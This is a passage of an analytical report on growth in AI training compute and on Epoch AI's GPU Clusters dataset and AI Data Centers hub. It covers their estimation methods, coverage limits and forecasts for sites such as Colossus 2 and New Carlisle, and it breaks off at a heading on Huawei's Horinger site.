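Epoch also tested whether its trend could have predicted later models. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. From there, training compute would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 if it grew 4x a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it grew 5x a year. GPT-4's estimated training compute is between the two, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But GPT-4 was among the data used to estimate the 4–5x growth rate, which makes this result weaker support for the trend.

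A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3. Epoch found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10 in that period. Extrapolating those rates would have given between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the upper end is almost nine times the lower end.

The training compute of notable models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mainly because of higher spending and to a lesser extent because of better hardware, according to the September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Among frontier models since 2018, the increase in the number of chips was probably the largest factor, followed by longer training runs and faster chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4x a year, but that runs of much more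 than a year seem unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth in compute.

The models trained with the most compute are not always the best, which limits what a forecaster can infer from growth in training compute. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 5x a year.

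No known training run since then has been larger than Grok 4's. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute of the largest known run grew about 4.3x a year, a little below the trend of 5x. Extending the period to September 2026, with Grok 4 still the largest, lowers the rate to 3.2x. On the 5x trend, the largest model by that month would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times as much as Grok 4. Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't released the figures needed to check this.

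## The GPU cluster dataset of 2019 to 2025

Developers can keep the details of a training run secret, but they need a large cluster of chips for it, and the owners of such clusters often advertise them. Researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI used these announcements and other public sources to build a dataset of more than 500 GPU clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They called the clusters AI supercomputers, but Epoch later renamed the dataset GPU Clusters because many of the machines do work unrelated to AI.

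The paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Its results are useful to forecasters only if they would still hold with the other 80–90% included.

### How the authors found clusters

Most of the search was automated. The researchers ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and searched country by country for each year. These searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters, which the researchers checked by hand. They also went through the TOP500 ranking, Epoch's AI Models database, results from the MLPerf speed tests and a list of GPUs for rent. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong.

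A cluster qualifies if it uses AI chips, stands on one continuous campus and, when it starts operating, has at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster. A single building was rejected as the boundary because well-connected clusters can span several. Two other options, a radius of a few miles and any set of chips able to train a large model together, were rejected because owners rarely publish exact locations or network details. Because of the campus boundary, the dataset doesn't show when a developer trains one model across several campuses, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done.

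The 1% threshold rises with the size of the largest cluster. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and reached 2,000 by March 2025, when xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 200,000 chips. A new university cluster with 1,500 H100s would have qualified in July 2024 but not in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) instead gives a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s for all clusters after 2024.

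### Filling in chips, power and cost

Owners often don't disclose how many chips a cluster has. The TOP500 lists accelerator cores, so the researchers divided these by the number of cores per chip, and checked the method on clusters with known chip counts. Some announcements were vague, such as Amazon's claim of "more than 4,000" A100 chips, so the researchers chose a number and explained it in a note. If Epoch AI knows a cluster's power capacity but not its chip type, it sometimes estimates performance from the operations per watt of the chip the owner most likely used.

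Only 15% of the clusters had a power figure from the owner. For the rest, the authors calculated it:

peak power = rated power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead

The paper multiplies chip power by 2.03 to account for server overhead (other processors, switches and storage) and, for 2025, by 1.10 to account for facility overhead (cooling and power conversion). For xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips at 700 watts each, this gives 313 megawatts (MW), which the paper rounds to 300. Epoch later lowered the server factor to 1.82, which reduced the estimate to 280 MW although the cluster itself had not changed. The lower figure appears in *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's web page.

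Where owners reported power, their figures had a correlation of 0.97 with the dataset's estimates. The clusters differ in power by several orders of magnitude, so the correlation would be high even if many individual estimates were far off.

The cost estimate starts from public chip prices:

hardware cost = price per chip × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor adds the cost of the rest of the server, the second adds the cost of the network between servers, and the third applies an assumed 15% discount for large buyers. The result excludes the building and electricity.

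The formula can be tested on Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 37,632 AMD chips. According to Epoch AI, the formula gives $967 million, while the reported cost was $600 million, or $620 million in 2025 dollars. The estimate is 56% too high, probably because national laboratories get larger discounts. Epoch has a reported cost for only 28 of the 482 clusters in its public file. Most of those figures come from the public sector, so there are few for checking the formula on clusters owned by companies, which include the largest ones.

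Pilz and colleagues believe the true cost is within a factor of about 3 of their figure in 90% of cases. Colossus, which they put at $7 billion, could therefore have cost anywhere from about $2 billion to $21 billion. An error that affects all clusters by the same factor would leave the growth rate unchanged, as with the compute estimates for models.

### Upgrades, plans and doubtful reports

Each record describes a cluster at one point in time. Epoch creates a new record when an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips, and it links the old record to the new one. A user who adds up all the records without following these links will count some chips twice.

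A status field shows whether a cluster is existing, planned or decommissioned. "Existing" means Epoch believes more than 80% of the chips are available for training. A certainty field shows how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. Only the ratings "Confirmed" and "Likely" are good enough for analysis. Other fields mark possible duplicates and show whether the chips are on one campus. The starting date is usually the first date when a source confirms that the cluster is running, so most dates are a few weeks to a few months late.

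Filtering on these fields reduced the dataset from 825 entries to 470. It removed 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be on one campus, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were still planned. Of the remaining clusters, 389 started operating in 2019 or later.

Skipping this step can produce large errors. The planned clusters alone would contain 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in operation. Epoch recommends a processed file that already leaves out unsuitable entries.

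The strict rules also reduce the dataset's coverage. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without making clear whether they were on one campus, so the dataset leaves them out. For the same reason, it excludes 30,000 chips that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owns.

### Growth of the largest clusters

The growth rate for each measure comes from an exponential trend fitted to data on 57 clusters. Each cluster was among the ten fastest in the world in 16-bit arithmetic when it started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

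| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth among leading company-owned clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5x | 2.4x–2.7x | 2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x–1.8x | 1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x–1.7x | 1.5x |
| Power | 1.95x | 1.8x–2.2x | 2.2x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.8x–2.1x | 2.1x |
| Performance per watt | 1.34x | 1.25x–1.43x | 1.27x |

The performance of the leading clusters doubled about every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally to the growth. Their power use and hardware cost each doubled every 12 to 13 months. The performance of the leading government and university clusters grew only 1.9x a year, and the fastest of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

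These rates fit the growth in training compute. Measured in each cluster's fastest number format, the performance of leading company clusters grew 3.0x a year, while training runs got 1.4x longer each year. The product is 4.2x a year, the same as Epoch's estimate for the largest models from 2018 to 2024. But the two datasets aren't fully independent, because some clusters are known only from reports about training a model.

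In the dataset, the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. A long period without a new record model, like the one after Grok 4, therefore may not mean that developers lacked the chips.

The rate of 2.5x a year describes clusters that joined the top ten. The performance of the fastest cluster grew more slowly, at 1.9x a year. It rose 57-fold, from 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for Summit at Oak Ridge in January 2019 to 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for Colossus in March 2025. The record rose only sevenfold from January 2019 to June 2024, and Colossus then raised it eightfold within nine months.

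Summit was unusually large for its time. The paper found several clusters from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but left them out of its regressions because its data for those years were too thin. It acknowledges that including them would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips. It also argues that these early machines served scientific research and may not be comparable to later clusters that companies built for AI.

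### The projection to 2030

The paper projects the largest cluster in 2030 by applying the growth rates in the table to Colossus. By June 2030, the largest cluster would have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Its hardware would cost $200 billion, and the building would cost about $90 billion more.

According to the paper, the chips and the money are attainable. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of production in 2030, depending on how fast production grows, and OpenAI has already announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate data centers. The power is more doubtful, because nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no known industrial site uses that much. The paper predicts that companies will instead spread training over several locations, in which case the size of the largest cluster would no longer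 limit the size of a training run.

The paper describes its method as simplistic, and the result is sensitive to the growth rate. Starting from 300 MW, the 90% interval for power growth gives a range of 6 to 17 GW. The record holder's power grew from Summit's 13 MW to 300 MW, or 1.66x a year, and continuing at that rate would give about 4 GW. The faster growth rate of company clusters would give more than 9 GW.

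### How much of the world the dataset covers

To estimate coverage, the authors compared their data with four outside sources: estimates of chip production, reports of how many chips large companies own, an estimate of China's total computing power by the market research firm IDC, and Epoch's list of the largest training runs. The table shows some of the comparisons for the end of 2024. The coverage column is calculated from the two columns before it.

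| Group of chips | Estimated total | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 3% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
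| ByteDance's H100-generation chips | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

(The paper gives 20–37% for the H100 and H200, slightly more than its own counts imply. Its text also puts the coverage of Amazon's cloud business at 10%, while its table of companies has 0%. Epoch's documentation repeats the 10%.)

The dataset contains about 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million chips of all types, or 9–13%. For the eight companies the authors checked, it contains 14–16%. They estimate its overall coverage at 10–20%. The totals are rough because they come mostly from analysts and media reports that the authors couldn't verify.

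Coverage is uneven because chip sellers and cluster owners have different reasons to publish. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise successful projects. Google mostly keeps its TPUs for its own data centers and gains little by describing more than a few of those data centers. Governments tend to be open about their machines, while a company may announce only its largest cluster.

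### Which results survive

Epoch AI states on the dataset's web page that coverage varies but the overall distribution remains "broadly representative". The authors justified this by saying that the shift from public to private ownership was too large to be an artefact, and that they could check the country figures against other data. They did not extend the claim to individual companies or types of chip, because uneven coverage would distort those shares more.

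The growth rate is the most robust of the main results. It depends on finding the largest clusters, which owners have the most reason to announce, and a constant rate of omissions wouldn't change it. The dataset is missing some large clusters, since it has a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest training runs. But if its leading clusters for 2019 are correct and the true leaders of 2025 were twice as fast as the recorded ones, growth would be 2.8x a year instead of 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* later found a doubling time of seven months for the largest single site, using newer data.

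The shift to private ownership also remains after allowing for the dataset's incomplete coverage, though its size is less certain. Companies' share of recorded performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, with mixed ownership making up the rest. According to the paper, companies publish less, so the true private share may be higher, but the same applies to 2019. If the dataset covered half of all public clusters but only 15% of private ones throughout, the private share would have risen from about 69% to 95%, and companies would already have held the majority in 2019.

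Country shares are weaker evidence, because the dataset's coverage may differ between countries. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of recorded performance and China about 15%. Suppose the dataset covered 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, both within its estimated range of coverage, and 15% elsewhere. The true shares would then be 84% and 8%. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, the shares would be 63% and 25%. The United States leads in either case, but China's share could be about half the recorded figure or well above it.

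A single cluster can also shift national shares noticeably. Colossus had slightly more 16-bit performance than all the recorded Chinese clusters combined, and without it the American share would fall from 75% to about 70%.

The size of the American lead over China also depends on the unit. The paper gives American clusters 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and Chinese clusters 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8. In H100 equivalents, which use the fastest number format that each chip supports, the figures are 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. The paper's text puts the lead at "almost 9 times", which matches neither ratio.

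An outside total was available for only one country, China. The dataset covered 10% of IDC's estimate of Chinese performance at the end of 2023 and 20% a year later. Over that year, recorded Chinese performance grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. Better coverage therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the recorded growth.

Earlier, China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, but the authors weren't sure whether this rise was real. Their coverage of China stayed between 12% and 14% from 2020 to 2022, so better Chinese data can't explain the rise in those years. Either China's share really grew or the dataset missed more clusters in other countries.

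Location also says little about who uses a cluster, since a Chinese or European developer may rent chips in the United States.

### The anonymized Chinese records

Epoch AI removes the names and source links of Chinese clusters from the public file and rounds their numbers to one significant figure to protect its sources. Reports had suggested that Chinese organisations became less open after American think tanks drew attention to their publications. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese websites cited in public reports later removed the information or replaced it with malware. They also withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters, but researchers can ask for access to it. Epoch may also give trusted researchers the full data.

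Rounding can cause a sizeable error in a single record. An entry of 10,000 chips could represent anything from 9,500 to just under 15,000. Many of these errors cancel out in a national total, but errors in the largest clusters, which dominate the total, may not.

The missing names and links are a bigger loss. Users can't look up the source of a Chinese entry they doubt, or tell whether the file already includes a Chinese cluster they have just learned of. Chinese records are where users most need to check sources, since official announcements in China often leave out the type and number of chips, and some give a combined total for several sites. In the public file, the owner is blank for about 41% of the 482 records, and so is the type of chip, probably largely because of the anonymization.

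### A retired dataset that people still use

By late April 2026, Epoch AI had deprecated the GPU Clusters dataset and was directing users to its site-level Frontier Data Centers database, now called AI Data Centers.

The old dataset is easy to mistake for a current one. Its web page has a deprecation notice at the top, but the text further down still includes a promise to add major clusters within a month of their announcement. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), the documentation that accompanies the file, still described the download as "refreshed daily". However, the coverage estimate and the published shares date from early 2025. The American, Chinese and European clusters in the paper add up to about 1 million H100 equivalents, while chipmakers had delivered about 15 million worldwide by the end of 2025.

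Some users have already drawn the wrong conclusions. By June 2026 the website Tech Jack Solutions was citing Epoch AI's "updated" GPU Clusters database as the source for 3.3x annual growth in global computing capacity. That rate belongs to a different series, but the website attached the 10–20% coverage estimate to it. By July, Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* listed GPU Clusters as part of the baseline data for a public tracker of data centers.

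Another common mistake is to present shares of the dataset as shares of the world. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives the United States 77.6% of "global" throughput, but the figure is a share of the 482 clusters it mapped. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a web summary of the paper, also opens by claiming that companies own 80% of "all AI supercomputers", although the figure covers only clusters in the dataset.

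## Data centers measured from satellite images and permits

The GPU Clusters dataset depended on what owners chose to announce. Epoch AI replaced it with the AI Data Centers hub, which uses evidence that owners can't easily hide. AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment, which is usually visible from above. The owner also needs permits for the site's generators.

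### Finding a site

Epoch AI's staff first hear of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. Epoch's *Methodology* describes how they found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after reading about them in the New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

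Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days that are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Epoch needs pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count fans, so it buys images from commercial vendors. These images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

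Permits provide information that satellite images can't. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so Epoch can estimate the peak from the permit. At the largest AI sites, though, backup capacity is increasingly far below the peak, so Epoch has to check it against other evidence. Permits also cover buildings not yet under construction, but owners can change those plans.

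Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a chip owner or an operator. The buildings don't have to be networked. This definition is looser than the one in the GPU Clusters dataset, which required a single continuous campus. The hub mostly covers sites that started operating in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It includes a planned site only once construction has begun.

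### From cooling equipment to power and cost

To estimate a site's power, Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and estimates the capacity of each one from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It worked out how size relates to capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The rest is two short formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

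facility power = IT power × peak overhead

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. In the second formula, Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

Epoch's estimate of the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, closely matches a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, from which Epoch's model estimates a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or 211.7 MW using standard conversions. This confirms the towers' capacity, but not how much computing equipment Google has installed.

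Epoch knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the model's results with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using these same reference values, so its errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Overall, Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

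Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller mistake of the same kind could go unnoticed.

More sources make such mistakes easier to catch. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports, and others came from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 MW.

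Epoch estimates capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Epoch assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, so this equals about $43 billion per gigawatt of server power, close to the $44 billion it used in 2025. It applies the same rate to every site, regardless of the chips or the country. The hub's cost figures are therefore its power figures multiplied by a constant, and researchers can't use them to study whether some companies build more cheaply than others.

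### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It is a good example because Epoch could compare satellite images of the site with exact figures from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The table, based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), tracks the first part of the site to start operating.

| Step | Evidence or assumption | Result | Main source of error |
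|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 121 air-cooled chillers in an image of 8 September 2025 | Enough for about 200 MW | Capacity per chiller, up to a factor of 2 |
| Server power | SpaceX's filing | About 210 MW | SpaceX wrote only "compute power" |
| IT power | Server power × 1.14 | 239 MW | Same overhead assumed for every site |
| Number of chips | SpaceX's filing | About 110,000 | "GB200" can mean one chip or two |
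| Computing power | 2.53 H100e per chip | 278,000 H100e | Rated speed, which chips rarely reach |
| Capital cost | $38 billion per gigawatt | $9.1 billion | Same rate assumed for every site |

Epoch had to interpret two of SpaceX's terms, "compute power" and "GB200". It assumed that "compute power" meant the power of the servers alone. If SpaceX meant all the computing equipment, the IT power was 210 MW, 12% less than Epoch's estimate. GB200 is an Nvidia product that combines two B200 chips, but people in the industry often use the name for a single B200. Epoch counted 110,000 single chips, which gives each one about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the server. If each GB200 were a pair, there would be 220,000 chips with less than 1 kilowatt each. By Epoch's own factors, even the older and slower H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, so the lower count is much more plausible.

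Without the filing, Epoch would have had to start from the 200 MW of cooling and guess the type of chip. At the same power per chip, 200 MW would support about 92,000 chips, or 233,000 H100e, which is 16% below the estimate based on the filing. If that figure were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range would be 166,000 to 326,000 H100e.

A wrong guess about the chip type could matter even more. Epoch usually infers the type from the chips the owner was buying a quarter earlier. Trainium2 chips deliver about 750 H100e per megawatt at Amazon's Indiana site, while the chips in Colossus 2 deliver about 1,160. The same 239 MW of Trainium2 chips would provide only about 180,000 H100e.

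SpaceXAI expanded the site twice in the following months. By April 2026, Epoch believed that a second cluster of 110,000 chips was running. For June it recorded 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100e, based on the next expansion in SpaceX's filing, which was to add at least 220,000 chips. Epoch checked these figures against the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW, and the power equipment, which could supply about 900 MW. The check shows that SpaceXAI had built roughly enough infrastructure for the expansion, but not that all 220,000 chips were in place, because the cooling estimate could easily be off by more than the power that a third of those chips would use.

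### When a building counts as running

The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is harder to measure because Amazon cools the buildings directly with outside air, so there are no rows of fans to count. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) placed them in seven buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates 398 MW for those seven buildings, or about 57 MW each, which fits the reported chip count. It adds the same amount for each of the next nine buildings as they open.

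The dates also depend on Epoch AI's default assumption that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, the usual time for installing racks and networks. Epoch AI assumes a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Companies' own dates are no more precise, because some call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the first computing cluster is online.

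For New Carlisle's buildings 17 and 18, Epoch assumed that the roofs were finished a month after an image taken on 23 December 2025. It added five months for the usual delay and four more because nearby equipment was incomplete, giving an estimated opening date of 19 October 2026. The latest high-resolution image on the site's page is from June, when the buildings were still unfinished.

In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle as the world's largest data center by power, with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. Without buildings 17 and 18, New Carlisle would have had 910 MW and ranked second.

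Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images as direct evidence that a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A running site may still not be at full capacity. Epoch puts average power use at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### What images can and cannot establish

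In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who later led the work on the GPU cluster dataset, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, agrees that images can't show chips but considers them valuable for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity. Its evidence isn't independent of Epoch's, because the person who wrote its analysis had helped to annotate images for the hub.

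The strongest example in the analysis is the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows the foundations still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

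Images can also reveal breaches of permits. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its older Memphis site, Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove turbines. In October, after xAI had won approval for 15 permanent turbines, 12 were visible.

Counting turbines is easier than estimating a site's power capacity. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. The range includes the published figure, but an analyst who had only the images could not have told where in that range the capacity fell.

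The outside of a data center doesn't show who uses its chips, and the terms on which developers rent them are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 but doesn't give their shares. In data published in June 2026, Epoch named neither the owner nor any user of the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids, an Iowa site that may become the world's largest in late 2027. Forecasters need other evidence to estimate what a single developer can train.

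### How much of the world the hub covers

The hub has grown quickly since its launch.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| Start of 2026 | 17 | – |
| March 2026 | – | 26% |
| August 2026 | 75 | – |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | – | 46% |

The site counts for early 2026 and August come from the newsletter datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026). The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A more recent edition of the hub lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

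Epoch calculates coverage by dividing the computing power at its sites by the total for all chips sold, allowing three months for installation. In March, the figures were 5.2 million H100e out of 20.2 million. Both are estimates, and the 90% interval for December runs from 30% to 79%, so the rise from 44% to 46% means little. Coverage is still clearly higher than the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues estimated for GPU Clusters.

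The hub's total grows partly because more capacity is being built and partly because Epoch AI finds more sites, as with the Chinese records in GPU Clusters. The missing capacity also differs from the recorded capacity. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and may together have a lot of capacity, and most of the sites it tracks are in the United States.

### Growth of the largest site

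The size of the largest data center is a safer measure because it depends only on finding the biggest sites, which Epoch AI looks for first. In June 2026, Epoch found that the record for computing power at a single site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The table shows each increase in the record.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
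| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Epoch describes the trend as based on ten past observations, although its published data contain only these nine. (The data also include an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", a copy of Google's Omaha site. It doesn't affect the record, but anyone adding up all the sites would count Omaha twice.)

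With so few data points, errors in individual estimates affect the trend. Epoch expects its figures for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power, and within three months of the true date, 80% of the time. It ran 1,000 simulations, each time adding random errors of about this size to the data, with larger errors for less important sites, and refitting the trend. In 90% of the simulations, growth was between 2.3x and 5.1x a year, a doubling time of five to ten months. The simulations don't account for record sites missing from the data, and Epoch thinks it has probably missed at least one.

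The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling about every ten months (about 2.3x a year) since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Dividing the growth rate of the computing power record by that of the IT power record suggests that computing power per watt rose about 1.4x a year at the largest sites, although the same site doesn't always hold both records. The GPU cluster data showed a similar gap between the two growth rates.

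Extending the June trend to the start of December 2026 gives about 1.46 million H100e. Epoch AI's newest edition of the hub, published in late 2026, lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, almost exactly on the trend. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. The trend reaches about 5.3 million by that date, so Epoch's construction forecasts imply somewhat slower growth.

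The largest data center is also not necessarily the largest training cluster, because its owner may divide it among several users.

### Early forecasts and later estimates

When the hub launched, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. The forecast looked too high for most of the second half of that year, and in November Epoch AI still listed the site at 1.112 million H100e. The next edition raised that figure to 1.475 million, 5% above the forecast.

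Epoch also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those dates with its later estimates. Most of the later estimates are for IT power, which is converted here to facility power using Epoch's usual overheads of 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 1.1 GW on 23 March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 0.7 GW on 6 April, 1.3 GW on 15 June |
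| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW in late 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in late 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About 1.2 GW by 1 November |

Epoch correctly forecast which two sites would reach 1 GW first, and in what order, but both reached it later than forecast. Abilene, which Epoch had expected to be last, was probably third. Even with an overhead of 1.5, the highest that Epoch now mentions, Fairwater Atlanta would be below 1 GW and Prometheus would only just reach it. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected. That is still very fast compared with the other sites, which Epoch expected to take up to 3.6 years.

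Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is also running later than forecast. Epoch later dated the first phase to mid-April 2026 instead of March, and it now projects completion in the second quarter of 2028 instead of by September 2027.

All these comparisons use Epoch's own later estimates, because nobody else has published measurements for the same sites and dates. They would therefore miss any error that affected both the forecast and the later estimate. Epoch's estimates also change between editions. One version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives Abilene's capacity in spring 2026 as 0.6 GW and 500,000 H100e, while the newsletter version gives half as much. Both count four finished buildings, which at 147 MW each come to 0.6 GW. By November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gave 824 MW of IT power and 1.019 million H100e for the whole site. Researchers who use the hub should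 therefore save the edition they worked from.

SemiAnalysis ranked the largest sites differently at the start of 2026. Its top two, according to datacenterrichness, were groups of Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. New Carlisle, which Epoch expected to be the first to reach 1 GW, came fourth. SemiAnalysis counts linked campuses as one supercomputer and includes ordinary cloud computing. It estimated that the Columbus group had more than 1 GW in total but only about 500 MW for AI. Epoch estimated at the time that New Carlisle had 626 MW, all for AI.

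The two rankings may therefore differ more because of their definitions than their measurements. In Epoch's June 2026 data, Google's three sites around Columbus had a combined 437,000 H100e in January, slightly less than New Carlisle's 471,000. SemiAnalysis's grouping may be better for judging which company could train the largest model, since Google can train a single model across several campuses.

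### Huawei's site at Horinger

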